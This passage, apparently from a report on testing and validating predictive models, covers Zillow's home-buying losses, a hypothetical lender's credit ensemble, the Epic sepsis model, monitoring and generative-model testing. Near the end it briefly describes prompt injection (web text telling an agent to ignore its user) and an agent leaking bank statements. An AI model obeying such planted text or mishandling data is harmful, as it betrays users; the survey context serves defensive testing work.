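The company's later account is partly compatible with theirs. Zillow Group explains in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, that it adjusted its prices while the market was rising unusually fast so that it wouldn't offer sellers too little. When growth slowed in the summer of 2021, the adjustments pushed purchase prices above later resale prices. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined the case and that Zillow agreed three weeks later to settle for $212.5 million. If the settlement is approved, the allegations will not go to trial.

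The model and its use probably both contributed to Zillow's losses. The large profit in the second quarter came from a forecasting error, and Zillow would have bought most of the homes it sold by June before the alleged increases in its offers began. The forecasts were therefore unreliable even before managers allegedly raised offers. But an extra 4% to 8% on each offer is about as large as the loss Zillow expected in the fourth quarter. If the allegations are accurate, Zillow often paid more than the algorithm's price, and even a perfect review of the algorithm would not have examined those higher prices.

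The Federal Reserve lists manual adjustments, called overlays, among the reasonable responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. A reviewer should test the final price with the overlay included and ask what would lead managers to remove the overlay. Zillow's estimate of its own losses was also wrong, this time too high. In a February shareholder letter, Zillow Group (2022) reported that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected.

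### Outcomes that are missing or late

The lender has no repayment records for people it refused even under its loosest cut-off. The ensemble may approve some of them, and the reviewer cannot establish before the model is used how they would repay.

The lender could estimate the default rate among people it normally refuses by approving a random sample of them. If it lends to 200 and 12% default, it loses £144,000 on 24 loans, less the interest that the others pay. The default rate for the whole group is then probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. Some of the borrowers may also end up with debts they can't repay.

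Customers also choose which offers to accept, so a company can lose money even with an accurate model. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, or 10% overall. The errors average zero across all the offers, so the model looks unbiased in a test. But three-quarters of the homes the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average, which is more than Zillow's 2% limit. The acceptance rates are invented, and Zillow's real losses may have had little to do with this effect, but a reviewer should still ask for the errors on accepted offers separately.

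Other outcomes arrive too late to be of much help. If the lender counts defaults over the first year of a loan, it has to wait a year for results on the first month's loans, and by then it has made another 10,000. Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier but weaker warning, since some of those borrowers catch up and other borrowers pay on time for months before they default. The lender can use past loans to check how well early missed payments predicted first-year defaults.

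### Equal scores with different behaviour

Two models can do equally well on a test set for different reasons. The lender's data scientists might train the ensemble twice with different random seeds and reach 3.4% both times, with one version relying heavily on years at the same address and the other on years in the same job. If people in the test set who had lived at the same address for a long time usually had long-standing jobs too, the two versions would approve nearly the same applicants.

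Then a large employer closes. Its former workers still live at the same addresses but have been in their new jobs for only a few weeks. The first version keeps giving them high scores, while the second lowers their scores. If they turn out to be poor risks, the second version was the better choice, but reviewers could not have known that from the test score.

The reviewer can look for such differences by changing one input at a time in a few hundred applications and comparing the scores, or by listing the real applicants whose scores differ most between the versions. Both checks are quick, but they only cover changes that somebody thinks of, and they can show that the versions differ but not which one is right.

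### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model.

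*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* reported the first large external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, meaning a test on cases its developer didn't supply. It used University of Michigan hospital records covering 38,455 stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

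Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a correct prediction. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, when a high score agrees with the diagnosis but doesn't help anybody. A hospital could therefore have confirmed every figure on Epic's fact sheet and still not known whether the model would give its own doctors a useful warning.

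Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external studies of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's claim. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of several hospitals in which the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't use a single validation elsewhere, good or bad, to predict how well the model will work for its own patients.

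Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with the same coefficients at every hospital, while the second is an ensemble of decision trees that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. The second version appears to be better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false. A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts because most patients don't have sepsis. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary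 alerts.

### Decisions that change later data

Once people act on a model, their actions affect the data that will be used to judge it. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. In the records, this success looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to give similar patients lower scores.

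At the lender, refusals have the same effect. If the ensemble refuses most applicants from one region because of a local recession, few new loans from that region reach the next training set, and the model may keep refusing people there long after the economy recovers. Having people decide a small random sample of cases without the model keeps the evidence usable. If the model is good, some of those decisions will be worse than the model's. A hospital may be unable to justify withholding alerts even in a small random sample of cases.

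### Uses and facts outside the review

A review of the ensemble's use in ranking new applicants doesn't cover later uses, such as choosing existing customers for larger loans. The lender can guard against unreviewed uses by releasing scores only to approved systems, but this also delays good new uses.

Reviewers can also miss facts that nobody wrote down. The lender may be about to sign a contract with a broker who will send 3,000 applicants a year, or the person who corrects mistyped incomes by hand may be about to retire. Reviewers could learn both facts by spending an hour with the sales manager and another with the staff who enter the data. A small live trial may reveal facts that nobody thought to mention.

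### Testing in use

Each limit has at least one partial remedy, and all of the remedies cost something.

| Limit | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or conditions change | Test on other places and periods; monitor with a stopping rule | Obtaining outside data; keeping the old method ready |
| No outcomes for refused applicants | Approve a small random sample | More bad loans |
| Outcomes arrive late | Release the model in stages and watch early signs | A slower start to the savings |
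| Equal scores, different behaviour | Run the candidates unseen beside the old method | Delay and double running costs |
| Decisions alter later data | Decide some random cases without the model | Worse decisions in those cases |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Restrict access; review each new use | Delay to new uses |
| Facts missing from the documents | Interview staff; run a small live trial | Staff time; some customers exposed to errors |

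The lender could run the ensemble in the background, scoring every new applicant with it but still using the scorecard to decide. Three months of this would cost £37,500 and, if the ensemble is as good as its builders believe, postpone £90,000 of avoided losses. The lender would learn whether the inputs arrive correctly and how often the models disagree. It wouldn't learn how well the swap-ins (applicants only the ensemble would accept) repay, because it would still be refusing them.

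A live trial can answer that question, but an ordinary one has to be surprisingly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

loans. For rates of 4.0% and 3.4%, that is about 15,500 loans in each group, or more than three years of the lender's business. A trial with 1,000 loans in each group would probably catch a disastrous rise from 4% to 7%, but it couldn't confirm the promised gain.

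The lender can do much better by experimenting only where the models disagree. In the test set, 10% of the swap-outs and 6% of the swap-ins defaulted. According to the formula, detecting a difference that large takes only about 720 loans in each group. Whenever the two models disagree about an applicant, the lender could choose at random which one to follow. If disagreement is as common as in the test set, the lender would make about 750 loans of each kind in a year, and the results would be complete a year after that. During the trial the lender would give up half of the ensemble's benefit, about £180,000 in avoided losses, if the ensemble works, and would avoid half of the damage if it doesn't.

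### Monitoring under repeated checking

After release, a lender will want to check the model every month. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks, so false alarms accumulate, just as they do when an analyst tests many useless ideas. With independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in a year and 84% in three years.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem and applies it to mortgages that borrowers repay early. The same idea applies to defaults. Suppose the model gave one of the lender's borrowers, A, three times the odds of default that it gave another, B, and exactly one of them defaults this month. The chance that A is the one who defaulted is 75% if the model is right, but only 50% if its scores have become worthless.

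The lender starts with an evidence score of 1. Each month it multiplies the score by the probability of what happened if the scores are worthless, divided by the probability if the model is right. If B defaults, the score doubles (1/2 ÷ 1/4). If A defaults, it falls to two-thirds of its previous value (1/2 ÷ 3/4). If the model is right, the average multiplier is

3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, since otherwise the average winnings would exceed the stake. The lender can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm when the score reaches 20. If the model stays sound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Five surprising months in a row would take the score to 32.

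The calculation uses only which loans went bad, not how many, so a recession or a wave of refinancing that affects everybody equally doesn't trigger the alarm. Xu uses a separate measure for the overall level. If only that level has moved, the team can adjust all the probabilities up or down, but if the scores no longer separate good loans from bad ones, somebody has to review the model.

Xu tested the method on 1.3 million loans from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, using one model retrained every January and another left unchanged from 2015. The final test ran from January 2016 to August 2025. The level measure triggered an alarm for both models in January 2018. The evidence that the scores had weakened beyond an agreed tolerance never reached 20 for either model. Another rule, which detects any change in the strength of the scores, signalled a decline in the unchanged model in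 April 2018. That rule has a weaker guarantee, with a false alarm every 20 months or more on average.

Many teams simply watch the monthly AUC. Xu estimated that random variation and changes in the mix and number of loans could produce about 70% of the movement in the retrained model's AUC in the final test (plausible range 48% to 100%). A manager who reacted to every dip would therefore mostly be reacting to changes that don't mean the model has got worse.

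The method has limitations. It assumes that loans go bad independently within a month, apart from influences that affect everyone, and a factory closure or a flood would break that assumption. It can't detect a decline until the loan outcomes arrive. A long run of good months drives the evidence score close to zero, so a later decline takes longer to push it up to 20. The alarm is useful only if managers agree in advance what they will do when it sounds and the lender keeps the scorecard ready to take over.

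### Wording an approval

A reviewer who writes "approved" leaves other people to decide what the approval covers. Besides the versions and open points that belong in any written finding, the approval should state the permitted use and the events that would end it, in terms that somebody can check. "Monitor performance closely" gives nobody a reason to stop, while a threshold of 20 does. For the lender, the reviewer could write:

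> On past loans, version 3 of the ensemble avoided 30 to 90 more defaults per 10,000 loans than the scorecard. I recommend it for ranking people who apply directly to us. Where the two models disagree, we should choose at random which one to follow. This recommendation does not cover broker applications, interest rates or offers to existing customers. We do not know how applicants below our loosest past cut-off would repay. Any manual change to the scores or the cut-off needs a new review. The head of credit risk will check the evidence score every month and return all decisions to the scorecard if it reaches 20. The recommendation lapses after twelve months unless the credit committee renews it. Only the earliest loans will have a full year of repayments by then, so the committee should not treat a renewal as proof that the ensemble works.

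## How testing burdens compare with those of conventional models

Suppose the lender adopted its scorecard years ago without a live trial or a monthly evidence score, and a reviewer now wants both for the ensemble. The data scientists may ask why their model has to pass tests that the scorecard didn't. The usual answer, that learning systems need more testing than conventional models, is true when the conventional model is a simple spreadsheet, but much less true when it is a regression scorecard, whose numbers also come from past data.

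### The missing specification

Testers need what software engineers call a test oracle, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a mechanism that determines whether a program's output is correct for a given input. For a loan repayment spreadsheet, a financial calculator is an obvious oracle. Anyone with one can confirm that a loan of £10,000 over 48 months at 1% a month costs £263.34 a month.

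A lender can't confirm from one applicant's outcome that the applicant had a 7% risk of default, because the figure may be right whether the applicant repays or defaults. The lender can check it only by looking at what happens to many similar applicants. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, says learning systems are harder to test than hand-written ones partly because their behaviour depends on data and people can't fully specify it in advance. The lender uses a model because it can't write down the right decision for every applicant.

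Machine learning didn't create this problem. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool, credits the "oracle problem" to a 1982 paper by Weyuker. A hand-written simulation of rail revenue over 13 years has no oracle for its forecasts, and the lender's scorecard has none for its risk estimates. The designers of a conventional model can usually supply a specification of the method, however. A reviewer can then verify that each formula matches the specification, but the method may still be a poor guide to the future.

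*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework by a British cross-government group of software testers, compares testing a learned model with testing a fixed rule. In one example, people qualify for a benefit if they earn under £20,000 and have savings under £5,000. A tester can try someone who meets both conditions, people who fail one or both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. After a few more cases at the boundaries, the tester can be nearly certain that the rule works as written. For a learned model, the tester can only reach a level of statistical confidence that performance is above some threshold.

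Testers can catch some errors without an oracle by checking how two outputs relate. If someone adds a missed payment to an application and changes nothing else, the predicted risk shouldn't fall. Researchers proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), it is attractive because one relation can check any number of generated cases without anyone labelling the right answers. The lender could run the missed-payment check on 100,000 applications overnight.

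But a useless model can satisfy the relation. One that gave every applicant a 4% risk would pass the missed-payment check every time. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared such checks with labelled answers. The language models' original answer was wrong in about 37% of the test groups, and the relation checks flagged just over a quarter of those. They also flagged another 11% of all groups, where the original answer was right. Many of those flags probably came from a wrong answer to the altered question, which the labels couldn't reveal, but some were false alarms. Relation checks are therefore useful alongside labelled cases but a poor replacement for them.

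### Four kinds of model side by side

The table compares a repayment spreadsheet, the lender's scorecard, its ensemble, and a generative model that summarises phone calls with borrowers.

| | Spreadsheet | Regression scorecard | Tree ensemble | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Right output known for each input | Form of the equation known; right risk for one person unknown | Right risk for one person unknown | Many acceptable summaries |
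| Data tests | Inputs | Inputs, training data, split | The same, often with more inputs | Calls and test cases; supplier's training data usually out of reach |
| Code tests | Recalculate some cells | Test data preparation; refit and compare coefficients | Test data preparation; retrain with a fixed seed | Test the surrounding software; repeat each request |
| Inspection of logic | Read the formulas | Read the coefficients | Constrain or probe | Probe |
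| Outcome tests | Compare forecasts, if any, with events | Test set | Test set | Sample of summaries that people or software grade |
| After an update | Recheck changed formulas and whatever uses them | Repeat data and outcome tests | Repeat data and outcome tests, and probes | Repeat tests, even if only the supplier's model changed |
| Monitoring | Inputs and any forecasts | Inputs, scores, defaults | Inputs, scores, defaults | Inputs, complaints, graded samples |

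The scorecard and the ensemble differ mainly in how a reviewer inspects the logic. Both need training data and a cleanly separated test set, and both can go wrong when customers change. The work increases more from the spreadsheet to the scorecard, and from the ensemble to the generative model, than it does from the scorecard to the ensemble.

Breck and colleagues compare training to compilation, the step that turns a programmer's code into a working program. In machine learning, the "source" is both the code and the training data, so the data needs tests too, because an error in either ends up in the model. They advise teams to write down what each input should look like and have software check it. For example, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. Code that prepares the inputs needs its own tests, because a bug that affects the training and test data alike may be almost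 impossible to detect later.

Another problem, which engineers call training/serving skew, can arise when one program calculates an input for training and a different one calculates it in live use. Suppose the lender's training data records income per month, but its website sends the ensemble income per year. An applicant on £30,000 a year then appears to earn £30,000 a month. The test-set score would not change. Engineers can find the error by saving a sample of live applications, recalculating the inputs with the training code and checking that the values are identical. The scorecard needs this check just as much as the ensemble does.

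Code tests are harder when training involves randomness. A spreadsheet's owner can rerun a few fixed cases each month and investigate any change in the outputs. Breck and colleagues advise against comparing a newly trained model with saved results, because the outputs may differ for harmless reasons and the cause of a mismatch is hard to find. They suggest smaller checks, such as running one training step on made-up data or confirming that the model can memorise a tiny dataset.

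Changes also spread further through a fitted model than through a spreadsheet. A reviewer can trace the cells that depend on an edited formula, but if the lender adds one input to the ensemble and retrains it, any of the splits may change. Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini (2025), in *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*, a review of 124 papers, call this the "changing anything changes everything" principle. In their introduction, they also report, based on earlier papers rather than their own measurements, that dependence on data tends to cost more to maintain than dependence on code. A regression has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because adding a thirteenth input can alter the other twelve coefficients.

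### Reading and probing the logic

A reviewer can check the signs of the scorecard's twelve coefficients in minutes. A positive coefficient raises the predicted risk, so the one for missed payments should be positive. A surprising sign needs an explanation but isn't always a mistake. If two inputs overlap, such as total debt and number of loans, the regression may give one of them a negative coefficient to offset the other.

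The ensemble has no such list, and trying every combination isn't practical. Just twelve inputs with five values each would give 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. Instead, the builders can make the training procedure reject any split that would let predicted risk fall as missed payments rise. This guarantees the direction for every applicant, as the scorecard's sign does, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat if the real pattern is less simple.

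Where the builders haven't imposed a constraint, the reviewer can test how the model responds to changed inputs, for example by adding a missed payment to each of 1,000 past applications and counting how often the predicted risk falls. Each test takes only a few lines of code and adds little time. Choosing the tests is harder, because a reviewer who changes one input at a time will miss a fault that appears only when two change together.

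A reviewer who reads a scorecard and finds a sensible sign on every coefficient still doesn't know whether someone entered the incomes correctly or whether the scorecard predicts defaults well.

### How many cases an outcome test needs

The amount of data an outcome test needs depends on the rate the lender wants to measure and the precision it wants. It doesn't depend on whether a person or an algorithm chose the model's structure. To estimate a default rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the lender needs about

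n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

loans. For a rate of 4% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.0001, or about 1,475 loans.

The lender needs 1,475 loans from each slice it wants to measure with the same precision. Twenty equal slices would take 29,500 loans, almost three years of its business. Slices are rarely equal, though. If one region supplies only 1% of the loans, the lender would have to make about 147,500 to collect 1,475 there. For the 1,000 self-employed borrowers in the earlier example, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points.

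These figures are the same for the scorecard and the ensemble. A lender may still have more reason to examine the ensemble's results on slices of the data, because a flexible model can treat a small group in unusual, unintended ways. But a scorecard that gives everyone the same points for the same income may also misjudge self-employed people if income predicts default differently for them.

For some failures, such as a summary that says a borrower agreed to a payment plan when they refused, the lender may want to show that the rate is very low. If the true failure rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough cases that a system failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

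0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 cases without a failure are enough.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, a 1% limit requires 473 cases instead of 299. Extending a failed test until it passes would invalidate the 95% guarantee. Good systems can also fail, since one with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure.

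The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. If a tester rewrites each of ten phone calls in thirty ways, the resulting 300 cases may contain little more information than the original ten. In the missed-payment probe, if the risk doesn't fall for any of 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the same formula shows that it would fall for less than about 0.3% of similar applications.

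Reading a spreadsheet formula for a few minutes can often replace running hundreds of test cases, because the formula works the same way for every input. This is the clearest way a readable model reduces testing, but it only helps with checking the calculation. A lender that wants to know how often the spreadsheet's forecasts are badly wrong needs as many outcomes as it would for any other model.

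### Google's ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues turned their advice into 28 tests for production systems, with seven in each of four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Features and data | Inputs match written expectations; every input improves predictions |
| Model development | A simpler model isn't better; quality is sufficient on important slices |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible; staff can quickly return to an earlier version |
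| Monitoring | Training and live inputs match; prediction quality hasn't fallen |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand, then recording and sharing the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so its maximum is 7. Breck and colleagues chose the lowest total because they considered every group essential.

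Suppose the lender scores 4.5 for data, 5 for model development, 3 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its average is nearly 3.4, but its final score is the lowest of the four, 1, which indicates possible serious holes in reliability. Further work on the model wouldn't raise the final score. Automating two more monitoring tests would raise it to 3, which counts as reasonably tested. A score above 3 suits a mission-critical system, and one above 5 is exceptional.

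The team at Google interviewed 36 groups of colleagues about their systems. No more than 80% of the groups used any one test, although at least half had made some attempt at most of the tests. One group discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its inputs. Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service began making poor predictions in a single country. Checks for training/serving skew were among the least common, even though this fault had caused production problems for many teams.

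The rubric is nearly a decade old, and its designers had continuously retrained systems that respond within moments in mind. They based the score bands on their impressions of Google's systems but published no evidence that high-scoring systems failed less often.

The list of 28 tests also can't show how much more testing machine learning requires than a conventional model. The tests are additional to ordinary software tests, which supports the claim that learning systems need more, but many of them would suit a conventional model too. A pricing spreadsheet, for example, needs a reviewed specification, a comparison with a simpler method, an earlier version to return to, and a warning when a data source changes. If no similar list exists for spreadsheets, that may be because people have neglected to write one rather than because spreadsheets don't need it.

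### What teams test now

More recent surveys suggest that practice still falls short of such lists. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners in 2025 which properties they usually test or should test. Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers. Speed of response and bias each made up about 6%, and most other properties, including distribution change and fairness, came up only once or twice. Because the question also covered properties that practitioners thought they should test, actual testing may be narrower still.

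Practitioners know that testing is difficult. In *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), about 30% of those surveyed considered it acceptable for tests to exercise 70% to 80% of a machine-learning project's code, and another third wanted more. Respondents attributed lower coverage to unpredictable behaviour, complex pipelines and limited resources. One said that "people will opt not to do it if they can". Code coverage is also a weak guide here, because tests could run every line of the lender's code without revealing that an input contains information from after the loan was made.

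Monitoring is more common but far from universal. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 77% monitored their systems in use. About three-quarters of those who monitored had met problems in use, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems that other teams overlook, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. About 40% of respondents needed three days or more to find and fix a problem. Respondents' complaints about monitoring included false alarms, the work of setting thresholds and the cost of storing data.

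These surveys show that teams skip many of the tests that specialists recommend for learning systems. None of them included the same questions about spreadsheets or hand-written simulations, so they don't show whether owners of conventional models do better.

### Testing generative models

The lender's call summariser is harder to test than either credit model, partly because people have to decide what counts as a failure. Two correct summaries may share hardly any words. A summary may also be fluent and mostly accurate but get one payment date wrong.

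Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at Wells Fargo, an American bank, describe what validating a generative AI model adds to a bank's usual work in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. They wrote under the supervisory guidance that US regulators replaced in 2026. Validators can rarely check a large language model's training data, because it is vast and belongs to the supplier, so they have to rely more on testing the model's behaviour. For example, they can replace words in the input with synonyms or add spelling mistakes, then check that the meaning of the model's summary stays the same.

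Bhattacharyya and colleagues advise grading summaries separately for completeness, factual accuracy and fluency. Human graders are expensive. If each call takes ten minutes to grade, 299 calls take about 50 hours, and repeating the work for four updates a year would add another 200. Banks can use a second model as an automatic grader, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend having people grade a sample too, to measure how often the automatic grader is wrong.

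An imperfect grader weakens the zero-failure result. If it catches 90% of bad summaries and flags none of 299, the lender can rule out failure rates above about 1.1%, rather than 1%. If it catches only half, the limit rises to 2%. The lender therefore needs enough bad summaries in the human sample to measure the grader's detection rate, and may have to plant some.

The summariser may also give different answers to the same request. Suppose it misreports one particular call in 10% of attempts. A tester who runs that call once has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Validators should record the model version and settings. Where they can't repeat a run exactly, they should measure how much the meaning varies between runs.

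*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that ordinary test software has no built-in support for outputs that vary, and recommends checking the pattern of results across repeated runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that replaces "pass" and "fail" with three possible verdicts based on probabilities. A plain pass or fail can mislead when there are few runs. If 3 of 50 runs fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

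Agents add further conditions to test. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists the instructions, the state of the agent's tools, the policies it works under and the model's settings, and notes that testers may have to judge a whole sequence of actions. For example, a test that checked only the final decision would pass a lending agent that decided an application correctly after emailing the applicant's bank statements to the wrong person.

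Many teams deal with this burden by having people check the work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 74% of 31 survey respondents with agents in trial or full use relied on human evaluation. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 75% had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Some said newer models could break a working agent, so they kept old models running alongside new ones. Only 39% of survey respondents compared their agent with existing software or human work, so most couldn't say how much it improved on what they had before.

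Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found that 12 began with informal "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging whether the answers seemed good. These checks can reveal what to measure later, but they can't establish a failure rate. Teams that collected systematic results often couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the search for relevant documents or the model itself, so they didn't know what to fix.

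Public code shows a similar gap. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87% had conventional software tests, and about 50% had evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks. Only 5% had tests specifically for hostile instructions, such as text on a web page telling the agent to ignore its user. The true shares could be higher, because companies may run tests that don't appear in public code.

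Some of this work is familiar from conventional models. Practitioners surveyed by Lewis and colleagues thought about 70% of the properties they listed applied to both language models and older kinds of machine learning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend a familiar test, which is to compare the model with a simpler baseline. For the summariser, the lender could build a tool that copies the most important sentences from each call. If staff find it just as useful, the lender can use it instead and avoid much of the extra testing.

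### Conventional models that escape outcome tests

The argument so far may make conventional models look better than they are, because many of them receive little testing of any kind. Suppose the lender's finance team has a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's default rate from unemployment and interest rates. A reviewer reads every formula and finds no errors. This confirms that the spreadsheet does what its author intended, but nobody knows whether its forecasts are accurate. The ensemble, by contrast, came with a default rate measured on loans that were not used to train it, and a reviewer could challenge that figure.

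The lender could test the spreadsheet by entering the information available at the start of each of the past ten years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. If all ten were within one percentage point, the evidence would be encouraging but weak. By the zero-failure formula, ten successes rule out only miss rates above about 26%, even if the years are independent. The spreadsheet's author also knew how those years had turned out when choosing the formulas, and may have overfitted them to the past by hand without leaving a record of the versions that didn't work.

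Some conventional models are never tested against outcomes because the decision they inform is made only once. A company that uses a spreadsheet to value a competitor before buying it may wait five years to see the profits, and it won't learn what would have happened without the purchase. A machine-learning model wouldn't solve this, since there may be only a handful of comparable purchases to train it on.

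Being able to read a model can also give people too much confidence in it, because they can only notice a wrong number if they know what it should be. Anyone at the Department for Transport could have looked up the national income assumption in the West Coast rail model, but it still didn't match the figure the Department had given bidders.

A test set doesn't protect against a badly chosen question, and its result can be worthless if information from it leaks into training. But for decisions that a business makes thousands of times, it provides direct evidence about a model's predictions, which a review of formulas can't. Owners of conventional models used for such decisions should have to produce that evidence too.

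### Burdens that learning does not cause

People often attribute a testing burden to machine learning when something else causes most of it. The last column gives a conventional model with the same burden.

| Extra work | Main cause | Conventional example |
|---|---|---|
| Check training data, the split and leakage | Fitting a model to data | A regression scorecard |
| Probe logic that nobody can read | Complexity | A simulation with thousands of lines of code |
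| Collect large samples for many slices | High stakes for many groups | A hand-written rule for awarding benefits |
| Repeat the tests every quarter | Frequent change | A pricing spreadsheet that staff keep editing |
| Run the same case many times | Random outputs | A simulation that draws random economic scenarios |

Only the burden in the first row comes from learning itself, and the scorecard has it too. Learning tends to bring the other burdens because training can produce a model far more complex than anyone would write by hand, and because retraining is easy. But a company can limit them by capping the number of inputs, constraining the ensemble, fixing its random seed or retraining it less often.

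How often a lender refits a model can affect the testing burden more than the type of model does, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the lender needs 10 working days to test a new scorecard, 15 to test a new ensemble, and 2 to retest either after refitting it on newer data. Over three years, a scorecard that is never refitted needs 10 days of testing, while an ensemble refitted every quarter needs 37, almost four times as many. Of the 27 extra days, 22 come from the ensemble's 11 retests. If the lender also refitted the scorecard every quarter, testing it would take 32 days, only 5 fewer than the ensemble.

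Retraining the ensemble once a year would cut its testing total to 19 days, but the lender would use an older model for longer. One of the 28 tests at Google measures the effect of using an older model by comparing the results of models of different ages. The lender could train versions on data ending three, six and twelve months before the test loans and compare their default rates. If the oldest version does nearly as well as the newest, quarterly retraining isn't worth the 18 extra days of testing.
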